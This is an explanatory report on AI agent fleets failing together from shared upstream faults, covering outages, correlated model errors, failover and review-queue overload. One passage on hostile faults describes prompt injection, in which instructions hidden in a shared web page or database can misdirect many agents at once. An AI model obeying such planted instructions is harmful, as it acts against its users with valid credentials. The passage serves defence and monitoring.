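# When many AI agents fail from one cause: degraded modes and safe recovery

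## What a shared upstream fault is

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, through software tools or a machine it controls, with little step-by-step instruction. An upstream fault is a failure or abnormal change in something that many agents depend on, such as the model that makes their decisions, the company that runs it, a software tool, a stream of data, or an outside condition like working traffic lights. One such fault can make hundreds of agents go wrong, or ask a person for help, within the same few minutes, even though no agent has a fault of its own. Human review that can handle scattered, unrelated problems may then fail because the problems arrive together.

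### What agents depend on, and how their problems reach people

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues) catalogued 30 widely used agent products as they stood at the end of 2025. To qualify, a product had to choose its own tools, make at least three tool calls on its own in pursuit of a broad goal, and be able to change things on a computer as well as converse. A tool call is an agent's request to another program, for example to search a mailbox or issue a payment.

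Suppose a shop uses an agent to handle refunds. A language model reads each customer's message and picks the next step. The model usually runs on a provider's servers, which the agent reaches over the internet. The agent uses tools to reach the order database and the payment system, and it needs credentials (passwords or digital keys) to access them. Every request to the model includes the system prompt, which holds the shop's standing instructions. The arrangement also depends on banks being open and parcels moving.

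The shop's other agents probably depend on all the same things, and agents at other companies probably depend on some of them. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all 30 products rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Twenty of the 30 support the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools. Sharing a standard links agents less closely than sharing a server, since a broken tool affects only the agents that use it.

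An exception is a case that an agent stops on or passes to a person because it can't decide the case alone or isn't allowed to. The refund agent might find two orders under one name, or a refund might exceed its limit. Some systems also have a separate program that checks each proposed action and holds back any that breaks a rule. Exceptions go into a review queue, where people approve, refuse or correct the action, or finish the task themselves. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, count it as reliable behaviour when an agent detects a gap in its reasoning and escalates to a person.

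Products differ considerably in how often they require human confirmation. In the index, three command-line agents require it for sensitive operations such as editing files, and four browser products require it only for high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. On six business platforms, an event such as a new email can start an agent, which then works through the task with no person involved. A fault in an agent that never asks for confirmation produces no exception, so the review queue records only some faults.

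### Independent failures, cascades and common-cause failures

Failures are independent when they have separate causes. For example, one refund agent may fail because a receipt is illegible and another because a customer has two accounts, and neither failure makes the other more likely.

In a cascade, one component's failure causes the next one's. Xing and Lin (*Looking Forward*, 2025) think that failures in AI systems are more likely to travel upward, from hardware and system software to the agents that run on them. Failures also spread from agent to agent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes a literature review in which a lead agent divides a question among several subagents. If the lead agent gets the dates wrong, for example, every subagent searches the wrong years.

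Agents can fail from a common cause without any link between them. In *Post-Deterministic Distributed Systems*, He and Yu (2026) describe a hypothetical case in which three monitoring agents run on one model family. During a network disturbance, all three misread a brief timeout as a hardware failure and trigger an unnecessary failover, a switch to a substitute system. None of them misled the others, and comparing their answers would not have helped because the answers agreed.

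Nuclear engineers have studied this pattern since the 1970s because it defeats backups. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 listed the forms the single cause can take: a common property, process, environment or external event. For agents, these might be the same model, the same update procedure, the streets of the same city, and the same power cut. *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure*, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2018, defines common-cause failure as the failure of several redundant components (ones that can stand in for each other) from a shared cause within the period that a risk study covers. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a broader definition, "multiple failures of components from shared root causes", which suits agents better because many of them work side by side on separate tasks.

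The regulator also does not accept a successful test of the remaining equipment as a reason to lower the estimated risk of a common cause. The same caution makes sense when half the agents in a fleet still look healthy.

An operator can stop a cascade by cutting the connection along which it spreads. A common-cause failure has no such connection, so the operator has to repair or replace what the agents share, or restrain every agent that uses it.

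Common causes also undermine any staffing plan based on averages. Suppose each of N agents produces an exception in a given hour with probability p, independently of the others. Reviewers can expect Np exceptions an hour, typically varying by about the square root of Np. As the fleet grows, the hourly load varies less relative to its average, so a team with capacity modestly above the average will nearly always keep up.

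If a shared fault also makes every agent stop and ask in a small fraction q of hours, the long-run average rises only to Np + qN(1 − p), which a manager looking at monthly totals might not notice. But during those hours, the reviewers receive N exceptions instead of the usual Np, an increase by a factor of 1/p. The more reliable the agents are on ordinary days, the smaller p is, and the larger the burst is relative to a team sized for those days.

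A shared fault also makes second opinions less useful. If two agents each err in one case out of a hundred, and their errors are independent, both err on the same case once in ten thousand. If all their errors have a common source, both err once in a hundred, and the second agent adds nothing. Pan and colleagues therefore warn against multiplying agents' reliabilities without evidence that their failures are independent.

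### Four kinds of upstream fault

A loud fault takes a service down. Calls to it fail or time out, and the agents retry, stop, or hand the task to a person. A reviewer sees many exceptions within minutes, often with similar error messages.

On 12 November 2026, Exchange Online, Microsoft's email and calendar platform, failed in this way. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the outage lasted more than 24 hours. Microsoft features that did not depend on Exchange Online kept working, according to *Microsoft outage for 10 hours disrupts Outlook, Teams for thousands; businesses impacted* (Khaleej Times, 2026). Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, had trouble reaching users' emails, calendars and files, and OpenAI and Anthropic reported problems with the connectors that link their products to Microsoft's services. An office that had spread its agents across these three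 companies could still have found that none of them could read its email.

Inside Microsoft, the same event looked more like a cascade. Business Standard's *Microsoft 365 outage continues as company sees limited recovery in services* (2026) reports Microsoft's explanation that a process for setting up secure connections could not keep up, so servers stopped handling requests. Other servers had dropped out after failing automated health checks, leaving fewer machines to carry the traffic. Microsoft warned that restarted servers might become unresponsive again once traffic reached them. So one event can be a cascade for the supplier and a common-cause failure for its customers, who cannot interrupt the cascade.

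Even an obvious fault can be hard to trace. In February 2026, a cleanup job at the network company Cloudflare treated an empty value as an instruction to remove everything, and withdrew about 1,100 blocks of customers' internet addresses. Haranas notes that customers might not have recognised Cloudflare as the source. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* describes trouble at all three companies on the morning of 3 September 2026. The origin of that trouble was also unclear at first.

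A silent fault leaves agents running but makes their output or actions wrong. No call fails, so the fault itself raises no exception. A reviewer sees either nothing unusual or a few scattered complaints that could be due to chance.

Anthropic has published two detailed accounts of such faults. The earlier, *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), describes a routing error that began on 5 August 2025 and sent about 0.8% of requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to servers with the wrong configuration. A routine load-balancing change then made the error far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Two other bugs overlapped with this one, and the three together produced reports that "didn't point to any single cause". The company's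 tests missed the decline in quality, partly because the model often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

Another shared upstream fault occurred in March and April 2026, through changes to Claude Code and two related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes. The first lowered the default amount of reasoning. The second introduced a bug. Once a session had been idle for over an hour, the software discarded the agent's earlier reasoning at every later turn, so the agent continued with less and less record of why it had chosen its course. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. The third change added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of the agent's messages. Because each change reached a different share of users on a different schedule, the combined effect looked like a general, inconsistent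 decline, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the bug. Anthropic had lowered the reasoning setting deliberately, accepting lower quality for more speed, so even a supplier's intentional change can be an upstream fault for the agents that depend on it.

An environmental fault is a change in the world that affects every agent at once while the technology works as designed. When an airport closes, every agent that rebooks passengers runs out of permitted options within the hour. When a power cut darkened traffic signals in San Francisco in December 2025, driverless taxis stopped in the streets. The agents are right to stop and ask, so a reviewer sees a long run of sensible questions, none of which looks like a malfunction. Each agent that escalates is behaving reliably by the standard of Pan and colleagues, but the service as a whole can still fail if nobody is free to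 answer.

In a hostile fault, someone tampers with a shared component to misdirect the agents. One method is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a website or database and the agent acts on them as if they came from its user. Bengio and colleagues consider these attacks particularly hard to defend against because neither the user nor the developer controls the material. Staufer and colleagues found documented weaknesses to such attacks in two of the five browser agents in their index. If many agents read the same poisoned page, one attack can misdirect them all. The agents keep working with valid credentials, and a reviewer sees routine-looking requests or none at all. Pan and colleagues suggest monitoring whole sequences of actions, since steps that look ordinary individually may not fit the task together. An attacker can also watch how defenders respond and adapt.

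These kinds describe how a fault appears to the agents, whatever its original cause. Drone strikes damaged Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, and an agent that relied on them would have encountered a loud fault, a server that did not respond. One kind can also turn into another. A loud fault becomes a silent one if agents respond to a dead service by switching to a substitute model that replies promptly but less accurately.

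### The available responses

Operators can prepare a degraded mode, a predefined way of running in which agents do less so that the remaining service stays safe. Narrowing permissions removes some of an agent's allowed actions but keeps it running, so the refund agent can still look up orders but can no longer issue refunds. A pause stops agents from starting new actions and brings work in progress to a safe state, where it can be left unattended without the harm growing. Returning work to people means that staff take over tasks from the agents. Staged restoration then gives autonomy back in steps, each of which must pass a set test before the next begins.

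### Evidence from deployed agents

Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that agents that share a base model or the same tools "may also exhibit correlated failures", but that empirical evidence of this in deployed systems "remains limited". They expect that the risk may grow as multi-agent systems become more common. They add that earlier research on the reliability of agents dealt with conventional software and older forms of AI, and may not carry over to agents that run on language models.

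The incidents at Anthropic and Microsoft leave little doubt that one upstream fault can affect a great many deployed agents. They provide much less evidence about how often agents on one model make the same mistake in ordinary work, when no supplier has had a breakdown. The figures for the breakdowns are also incomplete. Anthropic counted requests and users, and the press counted complaints about Outlook, but none of these accounts includes how many agents failed together or how many were running at the time.

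## Finding what the agents have in common

An operator can work out before an incident which agents would fail together. The operator lists what each agent depends on, traces each item back to the companies and systems behind it, and groups the agents that a single fault would stop or mislead. How much the overlap matters depends on how likely the agents are to fail together, which several experiments have measured for language models since 2025.

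### Mapping the dependencies

The list for one agent covers everything whose failure would change what the agent does, from the version of its model to the outside conditions that it takes for granted. Suppose the shop from the previous section runs three agents, which issue refunds, answer questions about deliveries, and check refunds for fraud. The shop bought the fraud agent's model from a different company, hoping that it would catch the refund agent's mistakes. Part of the map might look like this:

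| Dependency | Refund agent | Delivery agent | Fraud agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and provider | Model A, first provider | Model A, first provider | Model B, second provider |
| Order records | Order database | Order database | Nightly copy of the order database |
| Payment system | Yes | No | Yes |
| Parcel carrier's tracking feed | Yes | Yes | No |
| Company login service | Yes | Yes | Yes |

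Each row shows a group of agents that can fail together. An outage at the first provider stops the refund and delivery agents but not the fraud agent. An outage at the login service stops all three, although they run on two models from two companies.

One dependency can affect different groups of agents, depending on how it fails. If the order database goes down, the refund and delivery agents stop, while the fraud agent keeps working from last night's copy. If someone loads wrong prices into the database, no agent stops, and by the next morning all three are working from wrong figures. Whoever draws up the map therefore has to ask, for every entry, what the agent would do both if that dependency were missing and if it were wrong.

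Rival AI companies sometimes depend on the same suppliers. SpaceX, whose AI business SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, rented a data centre in Memphis called Colossus 1 to Anthropic, the maker of Claude. According to The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, SpaceX could not make the site work well for its own models. ITPro reports that the deal covered all of the site's computing capacity, so Claude and Grok need not have run on the same machines. They could still both depend on SpaceX and on the same local power supply. An operator using Claude and Grok as backups for each other would need to know about the lease to see this connection.

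He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, give an example of why the depth of a dependency map matters. Two reviewing agents each query their own software interface. If the map stops at the interfaces, misleading both agents appears to take two faults. But if both interfaces read from one database, a single fault there is enough. He and Yu prove that discovering another shared ancestor can lower the number of faults a system appears to withstand but cannot raise it.

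The operator will eventually reach a supplier that will not disclose its own suppliers. He and Yu count such an unknown dependency as shared. Without some limit, this rule would put every agent into one group, since all of them depend on electricity and the internet. They therefore require the modeller to state in advance which faults the map covers, and any claim of resilience holds only for those faults.

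Insurers have an interest in such maps because a shared fault produces many claims at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three model providers account for over 80% of deployments. It recommends that insurers track this exposure across their customers and exclude losses they cannot yet insure, such as those from the failure of an upstream model provider. An operator's policy may therefore exclude a failure that affects the largest group on its map.

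### Different models reading the same evidence

The shop's fraud agent and refund agent used different models but the same order records. In He and Yu's terms, they belong to the same epistemic fault domain, which is the group of all reviewers whose judgement on a particular decision can be affected by a single upstream fault. "Epistemic" means related to knowledge. The reviewers may reason soundly and still agree on a wrong answer because they all start from the same false information.

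In one of He and Yu's test cases, an agent proposes to delete a backup copy of a database. The deletion is safe only if nobody is using the copy. A monitoring service wrongly reports no activity, while the network's traffic records and the database's own status page both show users connected. Three agents that all consult the monitoring service share one epistemic fault domain, even if each runs on a different model. Three copies of one model would not share one if each consulted a different source, at least for faults in the evidence.

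He and Yu measure this by counting the fewest root faults that could together affect enough reviewers to approve an action. Suppose an action needs three approvals from five reviewers, and three of the five read the same monitoring feed. The count is one, because a single fault in that feed could affect all three. Adding a sixth and seventh reviewer while still requiring three approvals cannot raise the count. To raise it, the operator has to change what the reviewers read or require more approvals.

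Adding reviewers to a panel and raising the approval threshold to match doesn't help if they all read the same feed. Suppose a faulty feed misleads each reviewer 94% of the time, independently of the others. A majority of three reviewers then approves the unsafe action with probability 3(0.94)²(0.06) + (0.94)³, or 98.96%. He and Yu calculate that this rises to 99.80% with five reviewers and 99.96% with seven. Majority voting helps when each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, but the faulty feed makes each reviewer more likely to be wrong.

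He and Yu also simulated three reviewers voting by majority on unsafe actions while one source of evidence was faulty. When the reviewers shared evidence, the vote approved 97.3% of the unsafe actions with three copies of one model and 96.8% with three different models. When three copies of one model had separate evidence, it approved 6.7%.

These percentages come from a simulation in which He and Yu set the probability that bad evidence would mislead a reviewer. The simulation used no language model, so it demonstrates the logic of the argument but doesn't measure how often real models would notice that a feed was wrong. The comparison also left out faults in the model itself, which would have affected all three copies. He and Yu have prepared 120 tasks for testing real models on the question.

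Giving reviewers separate evidence can create more cases for people to check. In the simulation, the reviewers disagreed in about 26% of faulty cases when they shared evidence and in about 91% when they did not. Disagreement is a useful warning that something upstream is wrong, but if every disagreement goes to a person, a faulty feed will fill the review queue.

### How a shared cause changes the arithmetic

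Reliability engineers often describe overlap with one number, β (beta), the share of a unit's failures that come from a cause common to all the units. If a unit fails with probability p, common causes contribute βp and the unit's own causes contribute (1 − β)p. For three units that back each other up, the probability that all three fail is then roughly

βp + [(1 − β)p]³.

If p = 0.01 and the failures are independent, all three units fail with probability 0.01³, or one in a million. In the beta-factor model with β = 0.1, the first term is 0.001 and the second is less than one in a million. All three units therefore fail about once in a thousand, roughly a thousand times as often as if the failures were independent, even though the common share is only a tenth.

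Adding a fourth unit would lower the probability of joint failure to one in a hundred million if failures were independent, but under the beta-factor model it would stay at one in a thousand. Adding more units cannot bring that probability below βp. To lower it further, the operator has to make the units more reliable or reduce what they share. Halving β would lower it more than any number of extra backups.

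In the model, a common cause always disables every unit. This fits three agents behind one login service, but it overstates the effect of a fault like Anthropic's 2025 routing error, which reached only a fraction of one AI model's requests. The operator of a large fleet also needs to estimate how many agents are likely to fail in the same period.

Let n agents each fail with probability p in a given hour, and let ρ (rho) be the correlation between any two agents' failures, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always fail together. The expected number of failures is np whatever the correlation. The variance, which measures how widely the number swings around that average, is

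np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

In the formula, each of the n agents contributes its own variance, p(1 − p), and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs contributes a covariance of ρp(1 − p). In a large fleet, pairs far outnumber agents, so the covariances make up most of the total even when the correlation is weak.

For 1,000 agents and p = 0.01, the mean is 10 failures an hour. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is about 3 with ρ = 0 and about 32 with ρ = 0.1. Adding agents smooths the load relative to its mean when failures are independent, but with ρ = 0.1 the standard deviation stays at about three times the mean however large the fleet becomes.

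Staffing for the mean plus one or two standard deviations would be a mistake, because correlated failures do not spread evenly around their average. Two fleets of 1,000 agents can both average 10 failures an hour, with a standard deviation of about 32 and a correlation of about 0.1 between agents' failures, yet need different plans. In the first, about 9 agents fail in a typical hour, and once in a thousand hours all 1,000 do, which is what the beta-factor model gives for β = 0.1. In the second, about 7 agents fail in a typical hour, and once in a hundred hours about 320 do. The first fleet's review team needs a plan for a rare total stoppage, while the second's will face a partial one every few days. The dependency map shows how many agents each fault could reach, but the operator still has to estimate how often each fault occurs.

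### How often models fail on the same cases

The value of 0.1 in these examples is an illustration. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) measured the overlap directly for pairs of agents. The experiment was preregistered, so the researchers fixed the hypotheses, sample sizes and main analysis before collecting the results. In each of its 18,000 missions, one agent handed its work to a second. The tasks came from retail and finance and included adding up orders, applying a refund policy and screening names against a watchlist. Ordinary software checked each agent's work against fixed rules, so there was no model judge that might have shared the agents' mistakes.

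The first agent always ran Mistral Small 24B. The second ran the same model in 6,000 missions, another Mistral model (Ministral 8B) in 6,000, and Google's Gemma 3 12B in the remaining 6,000.

| Second agent's model | Second agent failed | Both failed | Both failed, as a share of missions where either did | Log odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 37.2% | 36.3% | 90.0% | 6.66 |
| Different model, same vendor | 50.8% | 38.2% | 73.6% | 4.88 |
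| Different model, different vendor | 36.9% | 33.1% | 79.4% | 4.67 |

When the two agents were instances of the same model, both failed on 90.0% of the missions where at least one failed. Both failed on 36.3% of all missions, compared with the 14.6% expected if agents with the same failure rates failed independently. The second agent failed on 92% of the missions where the first failed and on 1.4% of those where the first succeeded. The log odds ratio measures the strength of this association, with zero meaning no association.

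Using a different model significantly weakened the association between the two agents' failures. Choosing that model from a different vendor brought no further reliable improvement, although Bhardwaj and colleagues had predicted it would. The share of failures the two agents had in common was lower with the same-vendor model (73.6%) than with the different-vendor one (79.4%), mainly because the same-vendor model, Ministral 8B, is weaker and often failed alone. The log odds ratio is not distorted in this way, and on that measure the difference between the two substitutes was within the range of chance.

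The column for joint failures matters as much to an operator. When the weaker Mistral model replaced the second copy, both agents failed on slightly more missions, 2,289 out of 6,000 instead of 2,177. Mistral's mistakes were less correlated with the first agent's, but it made so many more of them that the pair was no safer. With Gemma, which failed about as often as the original, joint failures fell to 1,987, a reduction of only about a tenth.

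In a handoff, the second agent may fail only because it received bad work. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore also ran two arrangements in which the agents worked separately on the same mission, and they found the association there too. In one of these arrangements, two agents kept the same model throughout while the researchers replaced a third agent's model. The association between those two did not change, which supports the conclusion that the replacement caused the differences elsewhere.

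The experiment has considerable limits. The models were small and failed on more than a third of the missions. The experiment tried only one substitute from the same vendor and one from another, which is too few to show that vendors never matter. Each substitute differed from the original in ability as well as identity. All the runs took place within about four hours on one day, and the tasks covered two industries. Bhardwaj and colleagues disclose that they chose the log odds ratio for the vendor comparison after seeing the data, though the same-model result holds on all five measures they report.

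In a secondary run, the first agent used Grok 4.5 and failed on only 33 of 1,901 missions. The second agent, still on Mistral Small, failed on all 33 of those and on 80 others, so both failed on 29% of the missions where at least one did. This suggests that more capable agents may have far fewer joint failures in total, but that their failures on hard missions may remain closely linked.

When agents vote, it also matters whether the wrong ones agree, because a wrong answer can win only if more than one agent gives it. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this agreement in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using existing results from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 42.3% of the time on average, against 12.7% by chance. On Stanford's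 Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they did so 60% of the time, against 33% by chance.

Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed more often, by about 7 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 2 on the second. This is compatible with Bhardwaj and colleagues' null result, because an effect that small would be hard to detect with one model per condition. Kim and colleagues also found that accurate models made more similar errors, even when their companies and underlying designs differed. Goel (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*, likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase. The Kim and Goel results both come from models that newer ones have since overtaken, and an agent doing open-ended work can be wrong in many more ways than a model answering a multiple-choice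 question.

A dependency map based on public information can miss a link between two models. In the Helm data, Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between the two. An operator can find such a link without the vendors' help by comparing the models' logs on the same cases.

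An operator who chooses a worse model because it is different may lose more in accuracy than the variety gains. In the same research, Kim and colleagues simulated employers who used language models to rank job applicants. When 20 employers each picked a model at random and interviewed their top quarter, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings had been independent. Yet in a related hiring simulation, the employers as a group ended up with the best applicants when they all used the newest models, which were more alike but also more accurate.

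An operator can also use records of joint failures to estimate reliability, instead of assuming that agents fail independently. If the operator knows only that each of four agents succeeds 75% of the time, the guaranteed chance that all four succeed together is zero, because each agent could fail on a different quarter of the cases. Bhardwaj and colleagues recorded how often each agent and each pair succeeded in one of their four-agent arrangements. From those records alone, they could guarantee with 95% confidence that all four would succeed at least 24.6% of the time. Adding the record for each group of three raised the guarantee to 41.2%, compared with an observed rate of 53.3%. The guarantee stops holding whenever a model changes, so the operator has to keep collecting the data.

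### Failover and the outages of 3 September 2026

Analysts commonly recommend failover to a substitute model or provider as protection against outages. On the morning of 3 September 2026, three companies that an operator might well have used as backups for one another had trouble at the same time. Charlie Dai of the research firm Forrester repeated the advice to ITPro afterwards.

Claude began returning errors at about 6:23 a.m. Pacific time and Grok at about 6:30, according to status pages cited in CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that a routing error blocked some users of OpenAI's ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex from about 7:43, and that OpenAI applied a fix at about 8:17. Anthropic's main incident ended at 9:16. OpenAI declared its own incident over at 9:55, according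 to Info-Tech Research Group's *Overlapping AI outages expose an enterprise resilience gap*. eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* notes that Grok's outage was the longest, at three hours and 37 minutes by its developer's record.

OpenAI blamed the routing error, and Anthropic blamed an infrastructure issue that it did not describe further. SpaceXAI attributed Grok's failure to an outage at its Memphis computing centre and apologised to its "compute partners" as well as to Grok's users. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) notes that SpaceXAI did not name these partners or explain what had gone wrong in Memphis.

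A common cause for the Claude and Grok outages is plausible because Anthropic leases capacity in Memphis, but neither Anthropic nor xAI confirmed one. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Cloudflare reported no matching failure, which makes a fault at one of the big cloud or network companies less likely. Some users also complained about Google's Gemini, but Google acknowledged no incident, and CircleID found none in Google Cloud's service history.

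Some people on the social network X also suggested that users who had lost Claude and Grok moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The order of events fits, since OpenAI's trouble came last. But OpenAI's routing error would explain the disruption without a surge, and nobody has published traffic figures that would settle the question. If they were right, failover would have spread the failure from one provider to the next.

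The cause made little difference that morning to an operator with Claude as its main model and ChatGPT as its backup. Switching to ChatGPT at 6:30 would have worked for a little over an hour, but from 7:43 to 8:17 Claude, ChatGPT and Grok were all impaired. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* reports 90-day uptime of 99.64% for ChatGPT and 99.4% for Claude's website. If their outages were independent, both would be down together for 0.0036 × 0.006 of the time, or about three minutes in 90 days. On 3 September they overlapped for at least 34 minutes. One morning cannot establish a rate, and neither service failed for everyone, but an operator who planned for failover by multiplying the two downtime rates would have badly underestimated the risk.

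Unrelated outages will also coincide more often as they become more frequent. The network-testing company Ookla counted days on which a service drew more than ten times its median number of problem reports from US users. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot had a combined six such days in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the last quarter of that year, and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini for seven, Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two. Because Claude was disrupted on 39 of the quarter's 90 days, an unrelated problem at a backup service had a more than two in five chance of falling on one of those days.

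These counts measure complaints, which rise with the number of users, so growth probably explains part of the increase. Claude had hardly any reports in early 2025, which kept its median low and made later days more likely to exceed the threshold. A disruption day may involve only a short interruption, and the totals do not show how often two services were disrupted on the same day.

Whether a backup helps depends on the fault. A second model from the same vendor helps little when the vendor's systems fail. OpenAI (2026) reports that on 4 March 2026 one of its internal scheduling systems carried out a large batch of queued actions at once, and several models had errors and delays for about 30 minutes. Switching to a different vendor would probably have kept agents running. For mistakes of judgement, Bhardwaj and colleagues' results suggest that changing the model matters more than changing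 the vendor. Neither change helps when the order database is wrong or the airport has closed.

The dependency map should also include the backup, with its own suppliers, credentials and tools. If every agent in a fleet switches to the same backup when the first provider has an outage, the whole fleet shares a new dependency within minutes, often one that has never carried the full load. An operator can divide the agents between two backups, test each backup with realistic traffic, and decide in advance which agents should stop instead of switching.

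## How a burst of exceptions overwhelms human review

When a fault also disables an agent's backup, or lies in the outside world, the agent may have to stop and ask a person. Operators usually staff the review team for an ordinary day. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, explains how such a team can keep up easily for months and then fall hours behind in one afternoon.

### Why waits climb near full use

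Suppose a fleet of 1,000 agents raises 300 exceptions an hour (the arrival rate). Twenty reviewers spend three minutes on each exception, so each reviewer can settle 20 an hour (the service rate) and the team can settle 400. Utilisation, the share of their time that reviewers spend on exceptions, is the arrival rate divided by the team's capacity, which is 300/400, or 75%.

The idle quarter of the reviewers' time keeps waits short. Exceptions arrive irregularly and some take longer than others, so a line sometimes forms even when the team has more than enough capacity on average. Spare time lets the reviewers clear that line before the next cluster arrives.

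For one reviewer working alone, a short derivation gives the average wait. Let λ (lambda) be the arrival rate, s the average handling time, and U = λs the utilisation. If a new case finds L cases ahead of it on average, including the one under review, it waits W = Ls. By a general result called Little's law, the average number of cases present equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each case spends there, so L = λ(W + s). Combining the two gives W = U(W + s), and therefore

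W = sU/(1 − U).

The derivation assumes that cases arrive independently of one another and that handling times follow an exponential distribution, in which most cases are short and a few are long. As U approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero and the wait grows without limit. For a team that shares one queue, the Erlang C formula, long a standard tool for staffing call centres, gives the equivalent figure. With a handling time of three minutes, the average waits are:

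| Utilisation | Exceptions an hour for a team of 20 | Average wait, one reviewer alone | Average wait, team of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 300 | 9 minutes | 6 seconds |
| 90% | 360 | 27 minutes | 50 seconds |
| 95% | 380 | 57 minutes | 2.3 minutes |
| 99% | 396 | about 5 hours | 14 minutes |

The team does much better than the lone reviewer because a case waits only when all 20 people are busy. At 75% utilisation, about one case in six has to wait. But a large team gets little warning that it is close to its limit. At 90% utilisation the average wait is still under a minute, but 10% more work, from 360 exceptions an hour to 396, makes it 17 times as long.

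### A two-hour fault in the example fleet

Suppose a shared fault adds 1,200 exceptions an hour for two hours. The team now receives 1,500 an hour and can settle 400. The formulas above no longer apply, because the queue never reaches a stable average length. The backlog grows by 1,100 cases an hour and reaches 2,200 when the fault ends. If the reviewers take cases in order of arrival, a case that arrives just as the fault ends waits 2,200/400 = 5.5 hours.

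The delay becomes serious long before then. A case that arrives t hours into the fault waits about 2.75t hours, so one that arrives after five minutes waits about 14 minutes, and one that arrives after half an hour waits nearly an hour and a half. An agent that needs its answer within 15 minutes has to ask in roughly the first five minutes of the fault.

About 600 ordinary exceptions also arrive during the two hours, and they wait as long as the others even though the fault did not cause them. The team could answer all 600 promptly if it could separate them from the rest.

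Hiring more reviewers helps less than a manager might expect:

| Reviewers | Capacity an hour | Growth of backlog an hour | Backlog after two hours | Wait for the last case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 400 | 1,100 | 2,200 | 5.5 hours |
| 40 | 800 | 700 | 1,400 | 1.75 hours |
| 60 | 1,200 | 300 | 600 | 30 minutes |
| 80 | 1,600 | None | No lasting backlog | Short |

With twice the staff, the queue still grows by 700 cases an hour. The team would need 75 reviewers to match the arrivals, and slightly more to keep waits short. The figures in the table also depend on everyone being at work when the fault begins. If the second group of 20 starts an hour late, the backlog reaches 1,800 and the last case waits two and a quarter hours.

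One such fault a month would raise the original team's average utilisation only from 75% to just under 76%, and a permanent staff of 75 would be busy about a fifth of the time. Few operators will pay for that many reviewers, so most of the protection has to come from sending fewer cases to review. Even after the fault ends, the original team has the spare capacity to clear only 100 backlogged cases an hour.

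The calculation assumes that an agent sets a blocked case aside and moves on to other work, since otherwise 1,000 agents could not have 2,200 cases waiting. Many agents cannot move on. For example, a driverless car waiting for permission to cross a junction stays where it is.

If every agent in the example fleet had to wait for its answer, the queue could never exceed 1,000, but most of the fleet would stop. Each working agent would raise 1.5 exceptions an hour during the fault, and reviewers would release 400 agents an hour. The number of working agents would fall to roughly 300 after two hours and settle at about 267 (400/1.5). An operator who watched only the queue's length would see it level off and might think that the worst had passed.

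### How reviewers' judgement changes under load

So far each case has taken three minutes, however busy the team was. An unfamiliar fault may slow reviewers down. At five minutes a case, the team's capacity falls to 240 cases an hour and the backlog grows by 1,260 an hour. Reviewers may instead hurry. Twenty people could keep up with 1,500 cases an hour by spending 48 seconds on each, and the queue would stop growing even if their decisions were poor.

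Engineers in the process industries, such as oil refining and chemicals, have long dealt with this kind of load, because one fault in a plant can set off hundreds of alarms. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that two operators at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before an explosion there in July 1994. The important alarms were among them, but the operators had only about two and a half seconds for each alarm.

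Industry guidance now limits how many alarms should reach one person. EEMUA 191, a guide from Britain's Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, rates an average of one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation as very likely to be acceptable, and more than one a minute as very likely to be unacceptable. For the first ten minutes after a major upset, it rates fewer than ten alarms as manageable, 20 to 100 as hard to cope with, and more than 100 as excessive. ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation, defines an alarm flood as beginning when one operator receives more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ending when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

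The example fleet sends each reviewer an average of 2.5 exceptions every ten minutes on an ordinary day and 12.5 during the fault, which would count as an alarm flood in a plant. The comparison is rough because a plant operator has to run the plant while answering alarms, whereas a reviewer may have no other duties. But an operator can acknowledge some alarms at a glance, while a reviewer may have to read an agent's whole record before deciding. Review software can also show cases one at a time, which keeps the reviewer from facing them all at once but leaves the rest waiting unseen.

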